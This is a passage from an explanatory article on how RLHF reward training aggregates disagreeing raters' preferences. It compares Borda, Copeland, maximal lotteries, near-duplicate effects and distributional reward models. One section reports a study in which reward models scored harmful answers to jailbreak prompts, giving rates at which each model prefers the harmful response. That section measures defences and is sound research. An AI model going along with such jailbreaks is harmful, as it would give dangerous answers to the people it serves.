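The model gets each colour's average win rate right. Red, for example, wins 70% of its comparisons with other colours in both columns. But the model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, but these versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the theorem in nearly the form above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF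 with raters who disagree.

The proof holds even if raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it makes other idealised assumptions. There must be enough comparisons to reveal the true shares, and every response must face the same mix of opponents. If the developer compared red mostly with green and blue mostly with red, the win rates of red and blue would not be comparable. The best-fitting scores must also be finite, which they aren't if one response wins all its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to prevent this. Finally, training must be able to adjust each score separately. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can violate even a unanimous preference.

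### Which responses the developer compares

The Borda count in the theorem depends on D, so the winner can depend on which responses the developer happens to draw. Counting a comparison of a colour with itself as half a win, the five raters give

Borda(red) = 0.5 × D(red) + 0.4 × D(blue) + 1 × D(green)

Borda(blue) = 0.6 × D(red) + 0.5 × D(blue) + 0.6 × D(green)

Red's lead is therefore 0.4 × D(green) − 0.1 × (D(red) + D(blue)). The three probabilities add up to 1, so this equals 0.5 × D(green) − 0.1, which is positive only if D(green) is above 0.2. Reducing green's share of the responses drawn from 21% to 19% moves blue above red. Collecting more comparisons would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. Near-duplicates can have a similar effect, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a single exact copy of a response can change the Borda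 winner.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues treated the five answers as competing responses and inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else would value each one. When all five were equally likely to be sampled, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the winner. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration and inferred the values using a model of how people choose, so we can't tell from this example how often such reversals happen in preference training.

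### From scores to behaviour

Policy training scales each response's old probability by exp(β × r), so responses with a higher Borda count gain more relative to their old probability. The Borda winner does not always become the most likely response, because another response may have started with a much higher probability.

Suppose the starting model gives each colour a third of the time. With the scores above and β = 1, the trained policy gives red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With β = 10, red rises to about 95.5% and blue falls to 4.5%. Blue is the first choice of three people out of five, but a gap of 0.31 between its score and red's has almost eliminated it. This also happens when voting rules agree. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the policy at β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split, but at β = 10 it gives the more popular response 98% of the time. Researchers call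 this narrowing "preference collapse".

Developers commonly sample the responses they compare from the model itself, so training the policy also changes which responses they compare next. After the first round at β = 1, green makes up 11% of the policy's output, below the 20% threshold. A developer who then collects new comparisons from the trained policy and fits a new reward model will find blue ahead of red. The same five people's votes therefore produce different winners before and after the first round of training.

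DPO, which has no separate reward model, inherits the same voting rule. It expresses the reward as

r(y) = (1/β) × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels because only differences between scores matter. If the policy can assign any probabilities, every set of scores corresponds to some policy, so finding the best policy is equivalent to finding the best scores. The ratio of new to old probability therefore ranks responses by Borda count, as Shirali and colleagues prove.

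A small change in how often responses are drawn can change which one DPO favours. In one example, there are two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. Both types choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the first two responses are drawn equally often, raising the third from 2% to 4% of the draws makes DPO favour the first response instead of the second. The result is this sensitive because the first two responses are almost tied head to head, with the first preferred 49.8% of the time. Such near-ties may well be common among several samples from one model.

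### Taking the majority first

If several raters judge each pair, a developer can replace their votes with the majority's choice before training. Every share P(y, z) then becomes 0 or 1. The theorem still applies, but a response's average now depends on how many head-to-head votes it wins. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this change turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule.

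The reward model then gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and if the majorities fit a single ranking, it reproduces that ranking. So in the colour example, blue comes first however often the developer draws green. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) also proves a limit on Copeland's loss of welfare that does not depend on the number of responses.

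The drawback of majority labels is that a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. In the colour example, plain fitting has no finite solution, because raising blue's score always improves the fit. The gap between blue's and red's scores would then depend on a penalty or on when the developer stops training, not on how many people prefer blue. With ordinary labels and a small β, a 40% minority still influences how often each response appears, but majority labels remove that influence before policy training begins.

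It is unclear how common this practice is. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems use majority labels, while Xiao and colleagues say only that some studies assume them. But Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often has the same effect by accident. Most pairs have only one label, because paying a second rater for every pair would roughly double the cost. A single label is always 0 or 1. They prove that if every pair of responses has exactly one label, the reward model gives the highest score to the response that wins all its comparisons, if there is one. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well despite violating so many voting principles.

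This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a single label is one person's opinion, not a majority's. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair of colours. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% produce a cycle. Red is therefore more likely than blue to look like the Condorcet winner, even though it loses to blue in a majority vote. On average, red wins 1.4 comparisons and blue wins 1.2, which are their Borda counts on a different scale. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts probably averages such labels to some extent, and so moves back towards Borda.

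Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 description of its training data, in which a labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If only one person ranks the responses to each prompt, the Condorcet winner is that person's favourite.

A developer can change the rule through the training loss as well as the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses that approximate Copeland, or the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. A developer could also mix two losses to get a rule between Borda and a majority-based one. Majority-based rules are hard to train with because their results jump at 50%, and training works best with smooth functions.

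### Compromise or blandness

Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable. For a model that serves everyone, this may matter more than getting the most first-place rankings.

Borda also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if raters choose without error and all responses are equally likely to be drawn, a response's Borda count is the share of responses that a rater likes less, averaged across raters. A rater who strongly prefers one response to all the others therefore counts the same as a rater who mildly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also prove that Borda ranks responses by their average value to the raters when individual deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for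 every response. This assumption is reasonable for random errors but less so for real disagreement, which affects some responses much more than others.

The case against favouring widely acceptable responses is that they are often bland. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the Borda count can strongly penalise a divisive response. Each response is a number between 0 and 1, and its value equals that number up to 0.8. Above 0.8, the value is twice the number half the time and zero the other half. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores learned from simulated comparisons followed the Borda count closely.

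Shirali and colleagues describe a case where a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Borda ranks medium first, although long and short summaries are each worth more to users on average. Because they assume that raters choose noisily, medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival. Its score advantage is therefore 0.013, which makes it just 14% more likely than either rival at β = 10 if all three started out equally likely. More reliable raters can make the policy favour this compromise much more strongly. If raters always chose the length they preferred, medium would win by two to one, and the same training would make it about a thousand times as likely as either rival.

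Switching to Copeland would not help here, because medium also wins both head-to-head votes. Majority labels would even turn its 50.3% into a complete victory. In the colour example, however, the majority's favourite loses under Borda and wins under Copeland. The complaints that Borda produces bland compromises and that it passes over majority favourites are therefore separate, and a majority-based rule reliably fixes only the second.

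An and Du suggest that Borda may be part of why some models feel like "the safe average". This is a plausible prediction from the theorem, but safety training and raters' own tastes could produce the same blandness. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varied only the voting rule.

The dependence on sampling is a more serious problem than the preference for compromise. A developer can defend choosing red by pointing out that nobody dislikes it much, but would struggle to defend choosing it because the model produced green 21% of the time instead of 19%.

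### Scores that show disagreement

Sometimes the problem is missing information in the data, which changing the voting rule can't fix. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give such information a low score, although it matters a lot to the minority who need it. With only two responses to compare, Borda and majority voting give the same result. Users' incomes are an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't in the reward model's input.

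Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits the means and standard deviations to the observed choices. A second version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, a wide spread marks a response on which judgements conflict. Dividing the variance of the means by the total variance gives a measure called r², which is lower when hidden context explains more of the differences in scores.

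They tested the method in 2023 on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the reward model was not told which criterion applied. In the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 when the model was trained on both. In the second version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the mixture. But 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in the first version and a single criterion in the second, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

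The experiment also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe response and one harmful one. For the distributional models, Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious score, taken from the bottom 1% of each response's range of scores.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
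|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, with cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score helped because a response that is helpful but harmful tends to have a wide range of predicted scores, with a very low bottom end. With the better distributional model, it cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, about half the standard model's rate, but accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. Without the cautious score, both distributional models chose the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The benefit therefore came from using the predicted spread to penalise disagreement, not from predicting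 the spread alone.

These figures show which response a reward model prefers, so they are only indirect evidence of how a chatbot trained on it would behave. The hidden disagreement was also unusually simple because it came from two sets of instructions. People may disagree in many different ways at once, and penalising disagreement would make a policy avoid any response that some people value highly and others dislike. In the Pell Grant example, a cautious score could rank the information even lower.

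The method also cannot distinguish a wide spread caused by people wanting different things from one caused by people making mistakes, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context. They recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spread before deciding how to handle them.

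## Near-duplicate responses and overruled unanimity

Reward training can also fail because of the responses in the data, even with consistent raters and unlimited comparisons. Copies of one response can change which response wins, and a reward model can give the lower score to a response that every rater prefers.

### How copies change the winner

In the colour example, reward training puts red first if the developer draws the three colours equally often, although three of the five people prefer blue. Now suppose the sample contains k blue responses that say the same thing in slightly different words, and the developer still draws every response equally often. Raters split evenly between any two blues, so the Borda counts are

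Borda(red) = (1.5 + 0.4 × k) / (k + 2)

Borda(blue) = (1.2 + 0.5 × k) / (k + 2)

| Blue responses | Red | Each blue | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.567 | Red |
| 3 | 0.540 | 0.540 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.533 | Blue |

Copies don't always help the response they duplicate. With four reds and one blue, blue also wins, by 0.583 to 0.567. Red's original lead comes from its unanimous wins over green, and extra copies of red or blue make green a smaller share of red's opponents.

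Adding a copy of one response can make a different response win. In a proof in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, 64% of raters prefer A to B, 64% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. A has the highest Borda count. Adding a copy of C gives B another opponent that it beats and A another that it loses to, so B wins. Switching to the Copeland rule would not prevent this, because the three responses start with one head-to-head win each and the copy gives B a second.

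Near-duplicates are much more common among sampled responses than among candidates in an election. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers and styles. One answer can appear many times with different wording, order or length, and the number of versions depends partly on how the developer sampled and filtered them. Someone can also add near-duplicates on purpose, for example when a developer submits many variants of a model to a leaderboard.

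### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

A developer can easily merge identical responses before training. Near-duplicates are harder because any cut-off for merging creates a jump of its own, where two responses just inside it count once and two just outside it count twice. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, who wrote *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define a smoother property. A training method is robust to near-duplicates if, for every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one always meets two conditions:

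- The original and the copy receive scores that differ by at most δ.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data show the true share of raters who prefer each response, since otherwise comparisons involving the copy could add information. It is stricter than the corresponding condition for elections, which Tideman introduced in 1987 and which protects only the winner.

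Standard reward training fails this test, so Procaccia and colleagues change the loss. They give each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. The new loss is

−Σ w(y) × w(z) × P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(y) × r(y)²

where P(y, z) is again the share of raters who prefer y to z, and λ sets a small penalty on large scores.

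In their example, the possible responses are the points in a square with sides of length 1. The developer samples three of the corners, then adds a near-duplicate of one.

| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | – | 0.395 |

The near-duplicate takes most of the original's weight because it lies slightly further inside the square. But the pair's combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420, and it gets closer to 0.375 as the two responses move closer to each other. If raters also feel almost the same about both, adding the copy barely changes the loss. The penalty on large scores then ensures the best-fitting scores barely change either.

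The weighted scores rank responses by a weighted Borda count. In the colour example, if red, green and the group of four blues each cover a third of the space, each blue has a weight of 1/12. The win rates then return to 0.633 for red and 0.567 for blue, so red wins again.

That result depends on how much of the space green covers. Blue would win if green covered less than a fifth, the same threshold that applied to green's share of the draws. With the weighted loss, the outcome therefore depends on how the developer measures similarity instead of how often the developer sampled each answer. Halpern and colleagues also note that someone still has to specify when two responses count as close. This is probably an improvement, because a developer can choose and publish a similarity measure in advance, whereas the number of blue responses is largely an accident.

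The measure can still be wrong. Developers usually compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each text. "Safe to take with alcohol" and "not safe to take with alcohol" might have similar embeddings because they share most of their words. Raters would judge them very differently, which violates the assumption behind the theorem.

### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

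Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted loss on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions focused on food, art or romance, then played three types of tourist choosing between them. Of these tourists, 40% ranked romance first, then art, then food; 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art; and 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-duplicates of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

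Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, which added restaurants. The Borda count predicts this switch. If the tourists always followed their stated tastes, romance would win 53% of its comparisons in the first dataset and art 50%. In the second, romance would win 50% and art 55%, because most tourists prefer art to food but prefer food to romance.

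With the weighted loss, the average scores were roughly the same on both datasets. Procaccia and colleagues estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points in the embedding space and counting how many fell nearest to each response. Many of these points probably don't correspond to a sensible description of Paris, but they got similar results with a second definition of the space that was closer to the sampled texts.

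The experiment shows that the failure can happen with real text and a small neural network, but it can't show how common it is, because the tourists have the same cyclic preferences as the raters in the proof. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to this prompt may not divide so sharply by topic. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses so that each group has more comparisons.

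### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

If every response can have its own score, reward training preserves unanimous preferences. Suppose every rater prefers response A to response B. Any rater who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so raters prefer A to each third response at least as often as they prefer B to it, and A has the higher Borda count.

This guarantee can fail in a real reward model, where the scores share parameters and changing one changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward model, which scores each response as a weighted sum of its features. Developers can build such a model by removing the last layer of a language model, treating the output of the remaining layers as fixed features, and training only the weights.

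As a small example, suppose the features are length and politeness, both measured relative to a response B. Raters 1 and 2 value the sum of the two features. Rater 3 wants short responses and doesn't care about politeness. Response B* is a near-duplicate of B, slightly shorter and slightly more polite.

| Response | Length | Politeness | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted score |
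|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0.469 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B* | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.005 |
| C | −50 | −50 | −100 | 50 | −0.576 |

All three raters prefer B* to B, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first. B* is one unit shorter and two units more polite than B, so it can score higher only if the politeness weight is more than half the length weight. The fitted weights are 0.0021 for politeness and 0.0094 for length.

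The other comparisons explain why the politeness weight is so low. Raters prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, so the fit favours similar score gaps for the two pairs. The gap between A and B comes from 50 units of length, while the gap between B and C comes from 50 units of length and 50 of politeness, so the gaps can be similar only if the politeness weight is small. The unanimous comparison raises that weight, but the other five pairs, on which the raters disagree, together have more influence.

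Ge and colleagues prove that this can also happen with losses other than Bradley-Terry. Their theorem covers every loss that is convex, never decreases as a wrongly ordered pair's score gap grows, and is lower for some gap than for a tie. For any such loss, there are responses and raters for which the best-fitting linear reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Their construction also relies on near-duplicates, because a tiny difference between two responses has little influence on the fit.

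The reversal would do little harm in the example, because the gap of 0.005 makes B only about 5% more likely than B* at β = 10 if both start out equally likely. The error can be much larger for responses that nobody compared during training. If the developer trains only on A, B and C, the politeness weight is zero, so every response shorter than B scores below it. A new response that is 40 units shorter than B and 80 more polite is worth 40 more to every rater, but it scores about 0.37 lower, which makes B more than 40 times as likely at β = 10.

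### Pairwise majority consistency and a Copeland-based rule

The example also violates pairwise majority consistency. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can produce it, this condition requires the fitted scores to give that ranking. Here the majority ranking is A, B*, B, C, and a linear model with equal weights on length and politeness would produce it. The colour example shows that the Borda count can violate this condition even when every response has its own score. Reversing a unanimous preference, however, requires shared parameters.

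Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency in linear models. But they also prove that no rule based only on which side won each head-to-head vote can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences. Sometimes no linear model can reproduce all the majorities, so the rule has to contradict at least one of them. Because the rule ignores the margin of each vote, it may contradict a unanimous vote when it could have contradicted a two-to-one vote instead.

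Ge and colleagues therefore propose a Copeland-based rule that treats unanimous preferences as fixed constraints:

1. Count how many head-to-head votes each response wins.
2. Exclude every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. Among the responses that a linear model could still rank first, put the one with the most wins first.
4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continue to the end.

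In the example, A has three wins, B* has two, B has one and C has none. A linear model can produce that order, so the rule returns it. The rule satisfies both conditions. It also puts a response first if more than half of the raters do, and moving a winning response up in a rater's ranking cannot make it lose.

The developer checks whether a response can take a given place by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. With n responses, the rule needs at most n × (n + 1)/2 of these checks, which is 10 for the example and about 500,000 for 1,000 responses. One set of weights has to score the responses to every prompt, so n may be the number of responses in the whole dataset. A dataset of 100,000 responses could require about 5 billion checks.

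The rule also chooses only an order, which many sets of weights can produce. It does not determine the size of the gaps between scores, which policy training depends on. Applying the rule requires knowing the majority preference on each pair and which preferences are unanimous, although Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample of raters. They describe their results as theoretical and report no test of the rule on a language model.

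### Richer reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. A polynomial reward model can include terms such as length squared or length times politeness. For polynomials of any fixed degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses on which training reverses a unanimous preference, even with only three raters. That means 4 responses for a linear model and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the parameters.

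The proofs of these theorems start with a fixed model and construct responses on which it overrules a unanimous preference. If the set of responses is fixed instead, a flexible enough model can give each one its own score, and it then does not overrule unanimous preferences on that set. The theorems therefore don't imply that a large reward model will fail on ordinary data. Hollender and Kraiczy expect their results to extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind language models, but they have not proved this.

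Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a fix in the data. Each comparison has a direction, meaning the mix of features on which the two responses differ, and a length, meaning how far apart they are. In the example, the responses in most comparisons are at least 50 units apart, while B and B* are about two units apart. They prove that a linear reward model preserves every unanimous preference, even for pairs that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two raters value different mixes of features.

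With even coverage, a rater's contribution to the loss depends only on the overall size of the fitted weights and on how closely they match the rater's own. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, the developer could shift them towards the direction everyone prefers without changing their size. The new weights would match every rater better, so the old ones could not have been optimal.

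For the Bradley-Terry loss, the fitted weights are then proportional to the average of the raters' own weights, once each rater's weights are scaled to the same overall size. In the example, politeness would count 3.4 times as much as length, so B* would beat B. But a response two units longer and one unit less polite than B would score below B, although raters 1 and 2 prefer it. So even coverage doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should, because with two opposed groups the condition makes the reward follow one group entirely if that group has 51% of the raters, and the other entirely if it has 49%.

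The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length during training. Covering all directions evenly is much harder because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. The developer would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take.

### Do these failures occur in practice?

None of these studies measures how often near-duplicates change the result of training at an AI developer, or how often a deployed reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Near-duplicates seem more likely to cause problems in everyday use, because developers often sample several responses from one model, and duplicating just one topic changed the winner in the Paris experiment. But near-duplicates matter most when the leading responses are nearly tied and raters disagree about them.

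Halpern and colleagues say that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they consider overruling it serious because it means ignoring the strongest possible agreement. Unanimity is more likely when the voters are a few written principles, the case that most interests Hollender and Kraiczy, than when they are thousands of people. For example, one response can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. A reward model that prefers the worse response is clearly mistaken, because all three principles favour the better one.

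Ordinary preference data would rarely reveal such a mistake, because each pair has only one label, and a reward model that disagrees with that label could be disagreeing with one unusual rater. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, so the linear theorems are a less exact guide. A developer could test for the mistake directly by writing pairs in which one response is better by every criterion and measuring how often the reward model scores that response lower. To test the effect of near-duplicates, a developer could add paraphrases of one answer to the training data, retrain the reward model, and check whether the other answers' scores change.

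## Randomised rules for cyclic majorities

Whichever response a rule picks from a majority cycle, most raters prefer another one. A randomised rule gives each response a probability instead of picking a winner. This suits language models, because a policy is already a probability distribution over responses. The best-studied randomised rule for cycles is the maximal lottery, which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn developed in 1984.

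### A game between two lotteries

A lottery here is any probability distribution over the responses. The majority margin M(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, minus the share who prefer z to y. Imagine two players who each choose a lottery, p and q, without seeing the other's choice. We draw one response from each lottery, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the opponent's. On average, the first player receives

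Σ p(y) × q(z) × M(y, z), summed over all y and z

A lottery p is maximal if this average is non-negative for every q the opponent can choose. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists. To check whether a lottery is maximal, we only need to consider opponents who always play the same response, because every other strategy is a mixture of those.

Suppose 12 raters rank three responses as follows.

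| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 to 5, B beats C by 8 to 4, and C beats A by 9 to 3, so the margins are 2, 4 and 6 votes. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing responses A, B and C. On average, an opponent who always plays A breaks even if 6c = 2b, one who always plays B breaks even if 2a = 4c, and one who always plays C breaks even if 4b = 6a. Since the probabilities sum to 1, a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6.

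Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C therefore gets the lowest probability, although it wins by the largest margin. If C were more likely, an opponent could win on average by always playing B. The Borda count, by contrast, gives B and C 13 points each.

Only the ratios between the margins matter, so A beating B by 0.2, B beating C by 0.4 and C beating A by 0.6 would give the same lottery. Raters with consistent rankings cannot produce margins that large, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, so the margins sum to at most 1. Model judges could produce them, because their own preferences can be cyclic. The rule still works in that case because it needs only pairwise comparisons.

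If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1, because an opponent who always plays the Condorcet winner beats any lottery that sometimes gives another response. In the colour example, where three of five people prefer blue to each rival, the maximal lottery always gives blue. Unlike the Borda winner, this result doesn't depend on how often the developer draws green.

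Linear programming finds the exact lottery quickly when the list of responses is short, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes its use for comparing AI agents. The lottery is unique when an odd number of raters submit rankings without ties.

### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that rank responses. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) applies his conditions to lotteries over responses. Brandl and Brandt assume that a rater prefers one lottery to another if the rater is more likely to rank a response drawn from the first above one drawn from the second than below it. They prove that only one method of comparing lotteries counts all raters equally and satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions. Under this method, one lottery is better than another if its expected majority margin over the other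 is positive, and the maximal lottery is the top choice.

This rule gives up the requirement of a social ordering. Collective preferences can still form a cycle, but some lottery is always unbeaten, which is enough to define a policy.

Independence here means that the collective comparison of two lotteries depends only on how raters rank the responses in those lotteries. A new response can still change the probabilities of the others. If A and B were the only responses in the example above, A would get probability 1. Adding C cuts that to 1/3 and makes B the most likely response, even though no rater has changed their ranking of A and B. The guarantee about probabilities is only that removing a response with zero probability leaves the lottery maximal.

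The assumption about raters is also questionable. It implies that someone who ranks A first, B second and C third prefers a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain. That would be a strange preference if A were barely better than B and C were dangerous advice. Brandl and Brandt show that if raters compare lotteries by expected utility instead, equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are compatible only when each rater sorts the responses into two groups, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

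Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, make a separate case for maximal lotteries, based on the principle that if two groups of raters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. The Borda count satisfies this principle, but no deterministic rule that always selects the Condorcet winner does. Maximal lotteries satisfy it and always select the Condorcet winner, which Brandl and colleagues offer as one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Maximal lotteries are also efficient, meaning that a response gets no probability if every rater prefers the same other response to it.

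Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities either. Suppose B comes in two versions that every rater ranks next to each other, and 8 of the 12 raters prefer the first version. A and C keep their probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, and the first version of B gets the remaining 1/2. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that, under mild conditions, no deterministic rule has both this protection against copies and the property about merging groups.

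The protection is weaker for near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that these can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose a paraphrase of B does exactly as well as B against A and C, and 51% of raters prefer it to B. The paraphrase then takes all of B's probability, but this is fairly harmless because the two versions together still have a probability of one half. Near-ties are more of a problem. If A beats B with 50.5% of the votes, A gets probability 1, but a paraphrase of B that raters like slightly more could beat A and reduce A's probability to zero.

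### Nash learning from human feedback

An exact calculation needs the margin between every two responses, which is impossible for all the texts a model could write. Munos and colleagues therefore introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023, which searches for the lottery through training. Its name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a version called Self-Play Preference Optimization, which works like this:

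1. Obtain a preference model, which predicts the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. It has no separate score for each response, so it can represent a cycle.
2. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
3. Reward each response with its average predicted probability of beating the others in the sample.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the responses with higher rewards more likely, then repeat from step 2 with the updated policy.

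The reward in step 3 estimates the response's Borda count against the policy's current output. Standard RLHF usually fits its scores to a fixed set of comparisons, whereas here the opponents change as the policy does. In the colour example, a policy that starts with a third of each colour favours red at first, but blue overtakes red once green falls below 20% of the output.

With a cycle, the policy may never settle, because the more often it gives A, the better C does against it. The algorithm therefore returns an average of the policies from all the rounds.

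As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It applies to both players, so policy π receives the following payoff against policy π′:

P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, starting model) + τ × KL(π′, starting model)

P(π beats π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium. For a single prompt, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to

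old probability × exp(win rate against the equilibrium policy / τ)

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate in place of the reward and 1/τ in place of β.

### Where the approximation breaks

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. With a penalty, the starting model also affects the equilibrium. The table shows the equilibrium for the colour example when the starting model gives each colour a third of the time.

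| Penalty τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The maximal lottery always gives blue, but Nash learning with a penalty above about 0.43 makes red more likely than blue. A strong penalty keeps green common enough for red's unanimous wins over it to affect the result. So a developer can use Nash learning and still get the Borda count's ordering.

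The preference model can also introduce error, because the policy reaches an equilibrium of the model's predictions and not of the raters' actual preferences. If 51% of raters prefer a response but the model predicts 49%, the less preferred response can win outright. Raters who see no difference between two responses can also distort the predictions. The theorem covers such raters if they choose at random, but not if they tend to pick whichever response comes first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore recommend randomising the order of the responses.

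### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard RLHF with self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking it for its favourite colour. They simulated populations with different preferences, drew 2,048 comparisons from each, and trained one copy of the model with each method.

| Simulated preferences | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, with three of five preferring blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
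| The same five people, with green added | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| A symmetric cycle of the three colours | Almost always one colour (green) | About a third of each |

The first two rows match the theory closely. Adding green changes the RLHF winner, while self-play stays with the majority's favourite.

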